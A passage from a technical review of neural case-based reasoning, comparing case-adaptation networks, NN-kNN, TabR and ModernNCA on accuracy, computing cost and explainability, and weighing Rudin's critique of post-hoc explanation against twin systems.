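| All (trained on all) | 5.97 | 9.58 | 8.14 | 7.49 | 7.86 |
| Under 20 | 8.95 | 10.18 | 9.18 | 8.62 | 8.09 |
| 50 to 70 | 15.51 | 17.32 | 14.74 | 14.85 | 12.02 |
| Over 70 | 32.77 | 35.84 | 32.11 | 33.05 | 28.83 |

The plain network was much more accurate than the adapted Siamese results on ordinary queries but less accurate on all the unfamiliar ones. One likely reason is that none of its training answers exceeded 50. The adaptation network had learned from pairs up to 30 years apart, so it could add 20 years to a retrieved age of 50 and predict 70, an age absent from the training data. Even so, an average error of 29 years for people over 70 is too large to be useful in practice.

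For ordinary queries, adaptation made the Siamese results slightly worse. The Siamese network had already retrieved people of nearly the right age. The adaptation network had trained on random pairs, which mostly differ more in age, so few of its training examples needed only a small correction.

### A network that can do without the retrieved case

If the adaptation network receives a full description of the query, it may learn to solve the problem without using the retrieved case. The explanation would then include a case that did not influence the answer.

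Ye, Leake and colleagues faced this problem when they extended the method to classification, also in 2021, because class labels such as "rejected" and "approved" cannot be subtracted from each other. Their network therefore took the features of both cases and predicted the query's class directly, instead of predicting a difference to add to the retrieved solution. A variant that also received the retrieved case's label was almost exactly as accurate as the simplest variant, which did not. Ye and colleagues attributed this to the label adding little information beyond the case's features. The same result would also be expected if the network made little use of the retrieved case.

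They argue that the network had learned to adapt because the weights on the retrieved case's features were not zero and because its accuracy differed significantly from that of a plain network on several datasets. Neither argument is convincing. Training almost never drives weights to exactly zero, even for useless inputs. The plain network also trained on single cases and the other on more than ten times as many pairs, which alone could make their accuracy differ.

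The adaptation network did about as well as the plain network overall. At the 5% significance level, the plain network was better on two of nine datasets (contraceptive choice and diabetes) and the adaptation network was better on two others (car ratings and white wine). The comparison used the best of five variants on each dataset, which favours adaptation. On white wine, the best variant scored 0.635 and the plain network 0.576, but copying the nearest wine's rating scored 0.657.

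The variant that most often performed best retrieves the nearest case from every class, adapts each one with a separate network for that class, and takes a majority vote. Because the program also retrieves cases from the classes that lose the vote, it can show the user contrasting examples as well as supporting ones.

#### Making the network predict a difference

In *Case Adaptation with Neural Networks*, Ye, Leake and Crandall (2022) acknowledged that networks working directly on pairs of cases could be predicting the answer instead of adapting the retrieved one. They redesigned the classifier to output a difference, as NN-CDH does for prices. Each label becomes a list with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, so that one label can be subtracted from another. If the classes are cheap, medium and expensive, "cheap" is (1, 0, 0), "medium" is (0, 1, 0), and "cheap" minus "medium" is (1,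 −1, 0). The network predicts this difference, and the program subtracts it from the retrieved label and picks the class with the highest number. If the retrieved flat is cheap and the network returns (0.7, −0.6, 0), the result is (0.3, 0.6, 0), or "medium". Because the retrieved class starts at 1 and the others start at 0, a small predicted difference doesn't change the label.

Ye and colleagues say that this ensures the network learns adaptations. The claim is too strong, because the network still receives both r and the difference between r and q, and one subtraction recovers the whole query. A network could therefore contain its own price estimator, h, and return h(q) − h(r) as the correction. The prediction would then be

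yᵣ + h(q) − h(r) = h(q) + (yᵣ − h(r))

The right-hand side is a direct prediction for the query plus the difference between the retrieved flat's price and the network's estimate of it. The same holds for the age network, which took both whole faces as input.

The design does guarantee that the stored price always affects the prediction. If the retrieved flat had sold for 10,000 more, with g unchanged, the prediction would be 10,000 higher. Suppose the network's own estimate for that flat is 225,000, which is 15,000 less than it sold for. NN-CDH carries that 15,000 over into its prediction for the query. This helps if the flat sold for more because of a quiet street that no feature records, but does harm if the cause was a bidding war.

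Removing the context r from the input restricts the network much more. If g receives only "ten square metres larger", it cannot distinguish a large flat from a small one, so it cannot predict the query's price without the retrieved case. Liao, Liu and Chao use this design, but it applies the same correction of 40,000 in both the centre and the outskirts. NN-CDH includes the context, which makes it more accurate but gives less assurance that its predictions are based on the retrieved case.

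Gradual AA-CBR, the network that treats cases as arguments, has a related constraint. Gould and Toni tie the rule for comparing a new case with stored cases to the rule for comparing stored cases with each other. They warn that if the two rules were unrelated, training might produce a network in which new cases bypass the case base altogether.

#### What the size of the correction shows

The correction has the same unit as the answer, so a program can display it. A buyer can question an explanation such as "This flat sold for 240,000, plus 30,000 for ten more square metres." If the search had returned a garage that sold for 20,000, the correction would need to be 250,000 to reach the same price, and the buyer would see that the garage had contributed almost nothing.

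A small correction means the answer stayed close to a real precedent. It does not show how the network arrived at the correction, because a network that priced both flats from scratch would also produce a small difference if the flats were similar. NN-CDH also does not explain why ten square metres are worth 30,000 in one case and 50,000 in another. The function g is an ordinary network with hidden layers, so its part of the price is no better explained than the output of any other network.

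### Adaptation against a plain network

The 2022 study compared NN-CDH with plain networks of nearly the same structure on five regression and five classification datasets. A version of it in Ye's thesis gives these error rates, in per cent, for regression with ordinary queries:

| Data | Plain network | 1-NN, copied | 1-NN with NN-CDH | Siamese, copied | Siamese with NN-CDH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
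| Airfoil | 7.42 | 6.94 | 5.71 | 6.49 | 8.82 |
| Cars | 1.52 | 1.63 | 1.38 | 2.19 | 1.72 |
| Student grades | 21.61 | 31.59 | 29.63 | 26.39 | 30.62 |
| Yachts | 7.53 | 11.48 | 8.05 | 2.18 | 7.71 |
| Energy use | 7.36 | 14.62 | 13.04 | 2.17 | 4.89 |

With cases retrieved by the simple search, NN-CDH predicted the price or measurement more accurately than copying it from the nearest case in all five datasets, but it made predictions worse in four datasets when the Siamese network retrieved the cases. On yachts and energy use, the Siamese network found cases with almost exactly the right answer, and NN-CDH more than doubled the error. With the simple search, NN-CDH beat the plain network on two datasets and lost on three. Small gaps deserve little weight because the plain network's error on yachts was 7.53% in one set of runs and 5.94% in another.

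Ye also repeated the earlier test with unfamiliar queries, removing the 40% of training cases most similar to each query. With the simple search, NN-CDH did better than the plain network on cars (4.31% against 5.00%) and energy use (14.88% against 17.96%), tied on yachts, and did worse on airfoils and student grades. The big advantage seen on unfamiliar cars in 2021 therefore did not hold across all the datasets. These tests used 50 queries per dataset, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant.

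For classification, NN-CDH with the simple search raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on two. The largest gain was on a dataset about balancing a scale, where accuracy rose from 79.0% to 97.2%, about the same as the plain network's. On credit applications, adaptation reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 81.1%.

Ye suspected that cases would have an advantage where different regions of the data follow different rules, and generated artificial data to test this. The first feature of each case determined which feature set the answer, and by what formula. With three regions, NN-CDH after a simple search had an error of 9.9%, against 17.5% for the plain network. With seven, NN-CDH did slightly worse than the plain network, at 25.5% against 24.4%. Ye was surprised that the plain network performed so well with many local rules. Siamese retrieval without adaptation did better than both, with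 errors of 4.3% for three regions and 17.9% for seven, but none of the systems came close to the short rule that generated the data.

Ye concludes that adding neural networks to CBR did not make it more powerful than a plain network, and that the remaining reasons to prefer CBR are that people can inspect the cases and a program can add new ones without retraining. Ye thinks CBR will need symbolic knowledge from people to do better than networks. These conclusions seem fair given the results, though the networks were small (two to four hidden layers of at most 128 units) and the datasets were tables.

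### Training retrieval and adaptation together

The Siamese results show that when a program trains retrieval and adaptation separately, retrieval may find close cases that the adaptation network then adapts badly. Adaptation-guided retrieval trains adaptation first and then teaches retrieval to find the cases that the network adapts best, but those cases may be far from the query. Ye points out that, in the extreme, the program could retrieve the same case for every query and leave the adaptation network to generate the solution.

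In 2021, Leake and Ye proposed alternating optimisation, which trains each half for a short while with the other held fixed. One round, as Ye's thesis describes it, goes as follows:

1. For a batch of training cases, retrieve the nearest other case according to the current distance measure.
2. Train the adaptation network on these pairs for a set number of passes, leaving retrieval unchanged.
3. Train the retrieval network for a set number of passes, leaving adaptation unchanged.
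4. Collect the next batch with the updated distance measure.

The adaptation network thus practises on the kind of pair it will actually meet. In step 3, the program minimises a mixture of two errors:

α × (error of the retrieved solution) + (1 − α) × (error of the adapted solution)

The program squares both errors and counts the first as zero if it is within a chosen tolerance. The setting α controls how closely the retrieved case must resemble the right answer before adaptation.

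Suppose the true price is 270,000. Flat A sold for 265,000, which adaptation changes to 272,000. Flat B, a studio, sold for 90,000, which adaptation changes to 270,500. With prices in thousands and no tolerance, A's squared error is 25 before adaptation and 4 after it, and B's is 32,400 before and 0.25 after. With α at 0, the program selects B. With α at only 0.1, A scores 6.1 and B about 3,240, so the program selects A, which a buyer would also accept as a comparable.

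Ye compared the three schemes on five regression datasets:

| Average error | Energy use | Yachts | Student grades | Airfoil | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 0.291 | 0.172 | 0.123 | 1.58 | 0.693 |
| Adaptation-guided retrieval | 0.149 | 0.226 | 0.306 | 1.74 | 0.323 |
| Alternating optimisation | 0.106 | 0.164 | 0.158 | 1.61 | 0.209 |

Alternating optimisation had the lowest error on three datasets and came a close second to separate training on airfoils. Ye chose α and the tolerance for each dataset after seeing how the other two schemes had performed, which gave alternating optimisation an advantage. With separate training, adaptation made the retrieved solution worse in most runs on four of the datasets. With adaptation-guided retrieval, the retrieved solutions were generally poor and adaptation made large corrections. With alternating optimisation, retrieval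 generally found a good solution and adaptation improved it, although this pattern was less reliable on student grades.

### Retrieval and correction in a single network

Alternating optimisation still trains two separate networks in turn. NN-kNN was the first step towards a single network for both retrieval and adaptation. Ye and colleagues tested the 2024 version on regression and classification, and say that nearest neighbours and the weights of features and cases fully explain its decisions. A k-NN method can blend the neighbours' prices, but it has no step that adds 30,000 for a larger flat. It adapts only in a limited sense, like the averaging of three neighbours that Leake and colleagues call "very simple adaptation" in their airfoil test. The 2025 revision takes a vote among stored labels and also has no step that adjusts the result for such differences.

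A further obstacle in regression is that a distance has no direction. A query ten units from a stored flat may be larger or smaller than that flat, so its price should be adjusted up if it is larger and down if it is smaller. *ProtoPairNet*, a network for predicting quantities, addresses this by comparing the input with pairs of prototypes instead of single ones. Its prediction depends on how dissimilar the input is to one member of a pair relative to the other, much as an estate agent might place a flat between a cheaper one and a more expensive one.

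TabR, a network for tables of data that Gorishniy and colleagues introduced in 2023, comes closer to NN-CDH. It converts the query and the stored cases into latent features, k for the query and kᵢ for case i, and retrieves the nearest cases, 96 by default. For each one it computes

valueᵢ = W(yᵢ) + T(k − kᵢ)

W turns the stored label into a list of numbers, and T is a small network that turns the difference in latent features into a correction to that list. TabR averages the corrected lists, giving closer cases more weight, adds the result to its own representation of the query, and passes the sum through further layers to get the answer. All the parts train together.

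Like NN-CDH, TabR adds a learned correction to a stored answer. Its correction module, T, receives only the difference between the input and the retrieved case, as in the network of Liao, Liu and Chao, but the latent features can encode some of the context. For example, if the network places flats in the centre further apart than flats on the outskirts, a ten-square-metre difference in floor area produces a larger latent difference in the centre.

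The formulas differ more in what a user could learn from them. NN-CDH corrects a price, so its correction is an amount of money. TabR corrects a list of latent numbers, and later layers combine 96 such lists with the query's features. The network can therefore predict a price from the query's features without using the cases, and nothing in the design prevents it from learning to do so. TabR's neighbours contribute to the computation, but the formula gives no simple figure for how much each one changed the price.

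### Language models with past cases

Large language models can also adapt cases that a program puts in the prompt. *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) describes such a system using the four steps of CBR. In the reuse step, the model receives the whole new problem along with the retrieved cases, so it could answer from the problem alone.

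*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* offers some evidence that models do this. Its 50 test sets each contained ten past credit card applications in plain prose and five new ones, which listed six to ten factors such as a stable job or missed payments. A formal method of arguing from precedents determined the correct outcomes. In one setup, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, both now old models, received all the cases in a single prompt. In the other, they handled each past case separately, and a conventional program then worked out the result. With the single prompt, the models sometimes just counted the applicant's good and bad points, even when explicitly told not to.

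With ten factors, GPT-4o was right 98% or 96% of the time, depending on the default outcome, when it treated each case separately, compared with 18% or 80% when it was given a single prompt without instructions on how to argue. With six factors, it was right only 24% or 46% of the time when it treated each case separately, which was worse than with the single prompt. The models tended to judge too many past cases relevant. This causes no errors when the new application lists all ten factors, because every past case is then relevant, but when it lists six, only about one in sixteen past cases is relevant.

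## Accuracy and computing cost

A twin system leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, so a hospital could add one to an existing network without retesting the network's predictions. A network that retrieves cases internally can give a wrong answer if it compares the input poorly with the stored cases. Its designers therefore have to show that it predicts as well as the ordinary network it would replace.

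The evidence on NN-kNN comes from small datasets and small networks. Researchers have given two other networks that retrieve cases, TabR and ModernNCA, much harder tests on tabular data.

### NN-kNN on small tables

Ye and colleagues reported in 2024 that the original NN-kNN had "equal or less error" than a standard network and k-NN with learned distance measures. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* repeats that version's best scores and compares them with those of the revised version and a network with four hidden layers. The table shows accuracy, and each 2025 score is for the best reported k.

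| Data | Cases | NN-kNN, 2024 | NN-kNN, 2025, one shared weighting | NN-kNN, 2025, four shared weightings | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 0.987 |
| Wine | 178 | 0.994 | 0.922 | 0.972 | 0.836 |
| Breast Cancer | 569 | 0.959 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.951 |
| Balance | 625 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.994 |
| Digits | 1,797 | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
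| Zebra (a) | 110 | 0.918 | 0.945 | 0.982 | 0.782 |
| Zebra (b) | 220 | 0.968 | 0.764 | 0.932 | 0.673 |

With four shared weightings, the revised NN-kNN beat the plain network on five datasets and lost on Iris and Balance. The gap is only two flowers on Iris and about five images on Digits, but the loss on Balance is about 26 cases out of 625. The 2024 version also did worse than this network on Iris and Balance, so the claim that its error was equal or lower does not hold against the newer baseline.

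The plain network's score on Wine looks suspiciously low. It misclassified about one wine in six, while the 2024 version of NN-kNN misclassified about one in 178. The training settings may explain the gap. On these datasets, Ye and colleagues gave NN-kNN a learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights) of 0.01, because training converged fastest at that rate and the rate helped to avoid poor solutions. They report a rate of 0.0001 for the baseline models. Training ended after 40 passes through the data without improvement, so a network taking such small steps may have stopped before it had learned much.

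### Why the Zebra datasets are hard

Ye and colleagues built the two Zebra datasets with classes that alternate in stripes. In Zebra (a), the classes alternate along x, and y is irrelevant. Zebra (b) is the artificial dataset on which NN-kNN learned to ignore a different feature in each region. Most of the standard methods scored below 70%. Ye and colleagues did not test why, but the layout of the data may explain it.

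Plain k-NN gives y as much weight as x. Suppose a query lies at (10, 50), a case from the same stripe at (11, 70) and a case from the next stripe at (18, 52). The distances are about 20 and 8, so k-NN picks the case from the wrong stripe. If y had a weight of zero, the distances would be 1 and 8, and k-NN would pick the case from the same stripe.

Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA), a method from 2004, learns a single linear transformation of the features for k-NN to use. It reached 98.1% on Zebra (a), where shrinking y everywhere is enough. It failed on Zebra (b), which requires shrinking y in one region and x in the other. NN-kNN with one shared weighting also did worse on Zebra (b), scoring 0.764 compared with 0.945 on Zebra (a).

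The plain network's output has to rise and fall once for every stripe, and with so few training cases and such small steps, training probably settled on a smoother function. A network with four hidden layers can represent stripes, so a better-trained one might do well. The Zebra results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary networks cannot learn such patterns.

### Images and film reviews

The larger tests used CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and sentences from film reviews (SST-5 and SST-2). The network assigns each sentence one of five ratings in SST-5 and labels it positive or negative in SST-2. The plain network had two convolutional layers for images and was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the words in both directions, for sentences. The frozen features come from the trained plain network.

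| Design | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SST-5 | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.689 | 0.875 | 0.376 | 0.776 |
| NN-kNN trained with its extractor, 500 cases | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.368 | 0.763 |
| NN-kNN trained with its extractor, 2,000 cases | 0.675 | 0.841 | – | – |
| NN-kNN on frozen features | 0.585 | 0.750 | 0.363 | 0.785 |
| Plain k-NN on frozen features | 0.647 | 0.869 | 0.352 | 0.782 |
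| Plain k-NN on raw pixels | 0.339 | 0.469 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, NN-kNN trained together with its feature extractor came within ten correct classifications of the plain network on 10,000 test images, a smaller gap than its own variation between runs. On SVHN, it classified about 200 fewer of the 26,032 test images correctly. That gap is more than twice the usual variation between runs, so it is probably a small but real loss. Plain k-NN on the network's own features did just as well on SVHN with no further training.

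The sentiment scores are too close to rank the designs. The test sets contain 2,210 and 1,821 sentences, so chance alone could easily move a score by a percentage point.

NN-kNN did much worse on images when the extractor was frozen, although freezing it helped on SST-2. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop on images to overfitting. They say that a pretrained extractor is not optimised for reasoning from cases, and that NN-kNN saw only 500 cases per query while plain k-NN searched all of them. The point about the extractor is unconvincing, because plain k-NN used the same features and did well. The number of cases may matter, although the jointly trained version got worse when it had more of them.

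### How far the claim of parity holds

Ye and colleagues conclude that NN-kNN is about as accurate as comparable neural networks and scales to larger datasets without losing accuracy. The image results support equal accuracy only against the plain network used in the comparison, which was weak. Networks from a decade ago classified more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a design that matches a network with 69% accuracy may not match one with 95%. Dong and colleagues' experiment reduces this concern, because a simple vote among neighbours was about as accurate as the much stronger ResNet18, but they did not test NN-kNN's learned weights and radii.

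Ye and colleagues also used accuracy on the test data to decide when to stop training. This tends to make every score too high, because the stopping point suits those test cases. They did this for all the models, so the differences in accuracy may be roughly right, but a model whose accuracy fluctuates more from one training pass to the next can gain more. Ye and colleagues explain that small datasets have too few cases to set some aside for this purpose. That reason doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

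The comparison favours NN-kNN because Ye and colleagues tried several values of k and reported only the best result, while a plain network has no k to choose. On the Wine dataset, setting k to 5 instead of 1 removed nearly all of NN-kNN's lead over the plain network. Someone with new data would have to choose k without seeing the test results and could lose most of the advantage.

Accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on SVHN when the number of sampled cases rose from 500 to 2,000. This raises doubts about scaling, because more cases should help if accuracy depends on finding close precedents. Smaller random samples may improve training by making it harder, much as noise can reduce overfitting. Or the extractor may learn to place all the images of a class close together, so that any 50 examples per class work about as well as any others. Either way, the experiment shows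 that sampling makes NN-kNN practical to run on 50,000 images, but it does not show that NN-kNN can make use of a larger case base.

In one CIFAR-10 run with an accuracy of 67.2%, the right class had one of the two highest totals for 82% of the images and one of the three highest for 90%. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but they do not report these figures for the plain network, which may well have had similar results.

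### TabR on larger tables

Tabular data is a demanding test for neural networks because people usually prefer gradient-boosted decision trees for it. This method builds a prediction from many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Popular programs that use it include XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2023) tested their network, TabR, on 11 datasets with 10,000 to 1.2 million rows. They tuned every model on separate validation data and averaged the test results over 15 runs. TabR had an average rank of 1.3, compared with 3.7 for a plain network and 6.0 for plain k-NN (lower is better). On California house prices, the errors were 0.400 for TabR, 0.499 for the plain network and 0.588 for k-NN.

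TabR was also tested on 43 datasets of up to 50,000 rows, from a benchmark that other researchers had used to show that tree-based models beat neural networks. TabR did better than XGBoost on 26 of these datasets, tied on 14 and did worse on three. It did better than CatBoost on 23, tied on 13 and did worse on seven. A plain neural network did better than XGBoost on only six and worse on 26. Each model in these comparisons was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models.

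When predicting house prices, TabR can gain accuracy by drawing on nearby houses. An intermediate version gave about 77% of its retrieval weight to houses within 10 kilometres of the house being priced. An earlier version with a different similarity measure gave them about 1% and was barely more accurate than the plain network. Retrieval did not help on the largest dataset, which concerns search results. TabR had a slightly higher error there than the plain network, and the trees did better than both.

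Retrieval can also make a network look better than it is. On a dataset of Facebook comments, TabR beat every competitor by what Gorishniy and colleagues call "unthinkable" margins. They found the problem through the retrieved cases. TabR often put an abnormal share of the weight on a single case, and many test rows turned out to have near-copies in the training data. The other models gained much less from these copies, so the error rates exaggerated TabR's advantage.

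TabR's later layers also receive the query's own features, so its accuracy does not show that a vote among stored cases alone would be competitive.

### ModernNCA, a vote among stored labels

ModernNCA is a better test of the vote because its answer is simply a weighted average of stored labels. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*, updated NCA by replacing its linear transformation with a neural network. (They are a different group from the one that built NN-kNN.) The network converts the query and the stored cases into latent features and measures the distance dᵢ from the query to each case. The weight of case i is

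weightᵢ = e^(−dᵢ) / (e^(−d₁) + … + e^(−dₙ))

Suppose three flats at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the query sold for 240,000, 300,000 and 360,000. ModernNCA gives them weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and predicts a price of about 265,000. The prediction can never exceed the highest stored price, because the weights add up to one and ModernNCA has no step that adapts a price to the query.

Ye, Yin and colleagues compared ModernNCA with 20 other methods on 300 datasets of between 1,000 and a million rows. They counted a difference as a win only if it was statistically significant. ModernNCA won against CatBoost on 114 datasets, tied on 81 and lost on 105. It won against TabR on 123 and tied on 108. Plain k-NN beat it on only 14% of the datasets. The table shows average ranks and average computing requirements for training, most of them measured on a Tesla V100 graphics processor.

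| Model | Average rank | Training time (seconds) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 4.56 | 87.5 | 5.36 |
| CatBoost | 4.61 | 20.5 | 1.06 |
| TabR | 5.36 | 173.3 | 10.13 |
| XGBoost | 5.62 | 4.5 | 0.84 |
| Plain network | 7.53 | 30.4 | 1.15 |

These experiments are much stronger evidence than the NN-kNN tests because they used far more data, kept the test set out of the tuning and included strong competitors. They show that a network can take its answer entirely from stored labels and still match the best tree program of the time, though it needs about four times the training time and five times the memory.

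ModernNCA compares cases with a random sample of the training set at each training step, but uses the full set to make predictions. Training with samples of 30% to 50% gave better results than training with the full set, which supports the idea that random sampling reduces overfitting. NN-kNN samples during prediction as well as training, so it might do better if it used the full set for predictions.

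### Changing data and newer competitors

Most of these tests split the data at random, so a query from June may have neighbours from July, whereas in practice a program predicts new cases from old ones. *TabReD* (2024) introduced eight industrial datasets, from areas such as finance and food delivery, whose test rows come from a later period than their training rows. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) found that on data of this kind, retrieval methods fell behind boosted trees and even a plain network with a richer encoding of numbers. Retrieved cases can be out of date, as last year's house sales are when prices have since moved.

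The weakness comes partly from how the models are trained. When Cai and Ye changed how they split the data for training and validation, retrieval-based methods improved more than any others. Ye, Yin and colleagues say this made ModernNCA competitive again and adding information about time helped further. They also warn that ModernNCA does badly when a table has far more features than rows, because distances become less reliable.

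Models that compete with retrieval networks have improved since 2024. In *TabArena*, Erickson and colleagues (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets in about 25 million runs. They found that TabM and RealMLP, two networks without retrieval, matched or beat boosted trees, as did foundation models for small tables, which are networks pretrained on many other tables. Thirteen of the datasets involve predicting a quantity and the rest a class, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims that a model is the best. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) names TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2 as the leading foundation models on TabArena.

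Foundation models of this type take the labelled rows as input together with the query, so they also require the stored cases at prediction time. But the rows and the query interact over many layers, so a user can't check the result as they could a simple vote. *TabDPT-Turbo* (2026) describes a model of this family designed for efficiency, with no retrieval step.

It is hard to say how TabR and ModernNCA now compare with other models. *OmniTabBench* (2026) left both out, choosing boosted trees, ordinary networks and TabPFN as its representative models. *TopBench* (2026) notes that no family of models performs best on all real datasets and that networks inspired by nearest neighbours do well on some. TabR and ModernNCA are probably still sensible choices for many tables, but the case that they are the most accurate option is weaker than it was in 2024.

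In *SIC*, one of the larger tests on images, Wolf and colleagues (2025) classify each image by comparing it with reference points taken from training images. They report accuracy competitive with opaque networks on dog breeds, everyday objects and medical scans.

### Memory and time per query

Unlike an ordinary network, a network with internal retrieval has to keep its training data. By a rough count, the plain network in the CIFAR-10 experiment has about 550,000 weights, assuming the usual pooling layers. Storing 128 latent features for each of the 50,000 training images takes 6.4 million numbers, or about 26 MB. That is very little storage for a modern computer, but it grows with every case, and 100 million cases would take about 51 GB.

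A twin that uses COLE also has to store its contributions, which take about 240 MB for 60,000 images with 1,000 features each. But a company could keep them on a separate machine, and the network would still make predictions if that machine failed.

A twin system searches its stored cases only when somebody wants an explanation, while a network that retrieves cases internally does so for every query. In the CIFAR-10 network, classifying an image takes roughly 6 million multiplications, and comparing its features with those of all 50,000 stored images takes about 6 million more. A full search roughly doubles the work for this small network, but would add little to a very large one. Sampling 500 cases reduces the comparison to 64,000 multiplications. TabR must also compute corrections for each query, which it cannot do in advance because they depend on the query.

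Retrieval adds the most computation during training, because the latent features change as the network learns and the program has to keep recomputing them for the stored cases. On the dataset of search results, a plain network trained in about two minutes and XGBoost in under four, while TabR took an hour and 46 minutes and was less accurate than either.

TabR took over 18 hours to train on more than three million weather records. Gorishniy and colleagues cut this to three and a quarter hours by finding each training case's neighbours one last time after the first pass through the data and reusing them for the rest of training. The error rose only from 1.315 to 1.325.

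### Adding and removing cases

Adding a case to a twin takes little computation. The program runs the case through the network, stores its contributions and can retrieve it for the next explanation. Adding the case does not change the network's answers, however. Changing them requires retraining the network and then recomputing the contributions of every case, which is the slowest step in setting up COLE.

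When a network retrieves cases internally, a new case can affect the next prediction. Gorishniy and colleagues trained TabR on part of the weather data and then added the remaining records to the case base without retraining. They concluded that such updates may be workable but called the experiment preliminary. Adding cases this way has been proposed for NN-kNN but not yet tested. Immediate updates also have a drawback, because a wrongly recorded sale can distort the next valuation.

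In both designs, deleting a case doesn't remove every trace of it unless the network is retrained. If a patient asks a hospital to delete her record, a twin system can stop showing it, but the network's weights still reflect it. A network with internal retrieval also stops using the record to make predictions, but its feature extractor, which was trained partly on the record, doesn't change.

Gorishniy and colleagues advise anyone considering retrieval to check whether using real training records for predictions is legally and ethically acceptable. They also point out that a program can restrict each search to a suitable part of the case base. For house prices, that might mean sales from the past year. In a twin system, this filter changes only which houses the client sees, but with internal retrieval it changes the valuation, so the network should be trained under the same restriction.

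## What each method shows about how the answer was reached

Deleting a stored case and rerunning the query, with everything else unchanged, directly tests whether that case helped produce the answer. In a twin system the prediction cannot change, because the network does not use the case base. The k-NN search returns the next-nearest case, so the user sees a new explanation for the same answer. In a network with internal retrieval, the deleted case no longer contributes to the prediction, so the answer may change.

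For the three-case vote described earlier, with every case weight at 1, the effect of each deletion is easy to calculate:

| Case deleted | Total for class A | Total for class B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.619 | A |
| Case 1 (class A) | 0 | 0.619 | B |
| Case 2 (class B) | 0.881 | 0.119 | A |
| Case 3 (class B) | 0.881 | 0.500 | A |

Deleting case 1 changes the answer from A to B. Deleting either of the others widens A's lead, because both voted for B. In ModernNCA, the remaining weights grow after a deletion so that they still add up to one. In the earlier example, deleting the nearest of the three flats, which sold for 240,000, raises the predicted price from about 265,000 to about 316,000.

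Deleting a case is a less clear test when a network uses prototypes. ProtoPNet copies the latent features of a patch from a training photograph into each prototype, so deleting the photograph afterwards has no effect, but deleting the head prototype would lower the woodpecker's score by about 6.5 points. If a retrieved case were deleted from a network that adapts cases, the network would retrieve and adapt another one. The result may hardly change if the network has learned to predict the answer directly.

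A case can be relevant even if deleting it doesn't change the answer. If the case base held an exact copy of case 1, deleting one copy would leave class A with 0.881 and the answer would still be A, but deleting both would change it.

### Deleting a case and never having trained on it

Deleting a case from the case base leaves the trained weights unchanged, so the deletion test does not show what the network would have answered had it been trained without that case. In a twin, for example, deleting an overpriced house from the case base has no effect on the prediction, but a network trained without that house might value the query lower.

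The same problem affects NN-kNN in a less obvious way, because it trains its weights and biases together and each stored case can affect how the others behave. Suppose the three-case example has a fourth case, from class A, at a distance of 5. With a bias of 4, its activation is only about 0.002, so deleting case 1 still makes B win. If case 1 had never been in the training data, training might have raised the fourth case's bias to 8 to cover this part of the data. Its activation would then be 0.881, and A would win.

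To find out, someone would have to retrain the network without the case, or estimate the result with a method such as influence functions.

### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin and colleagues prefer interpretable models, a position that goes back to Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of a black-box model's behaviour. She argues that the second model can't be completely faithful to the black box, because if it were, nobody would need the black box. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. A user who can't tell which ones are wrong has no good reason to trust the explanations or the black box.

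Closer agreement would not solve the problem, because two models can reach the same answers using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in it, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A model that included race could therefore predict COMPAS's output well and still misdescribe how COMPAS works. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

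Rudin also objects on practical grounds that when something goes wrong, engineers have to troubleshoot two models instead of one. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data and question their assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did. This evidence comes from one project, reported by an advocate of interpretable models, and the data had meaningful features. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage for images, where she recommends building some interpretability into the network.

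### The reply from twin systems

Rudin's first argument is against explanation models that could run on their own. A COLE twin can't, because its k-NN search needs the query's contributions, and computing these requires the network. Even a perfectly faithful twin would therefore still need the network.

Her 90% argument is also somewhat weaker against twin systems, because a twin's program can compare the labels of the retrieved cases with the network's prediction for every query and flag any disagreement to the user. If the network predicts "cat" and the search returns three dogs, the program can withhold the explanation or show it with a warning.

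But the check only covers the answer. A twin that picked random cases from the predicted class would pass every time, and Rudin's point about different features applies just as much to a twin whose labels always match. The problem is smaller for COLE because its distances come from the network's own feature contributions rather than an independently fitted model, though with several layers these contributions are only estimates.

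Kenny and Keane can also reply that they mainly claim to justify the network's answers. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, they object that networks with built-in prototypes are hard to train, less accurate than standard models, and require extra choices such as the number and size of prototypes. ModernNCA's later results weaken the objection about accuracy, at least for tabular data. Twins still have the advantage that they can explain a network already in use. A bank that has spent two years getting approval for a network, for example, may not be free to replace it.

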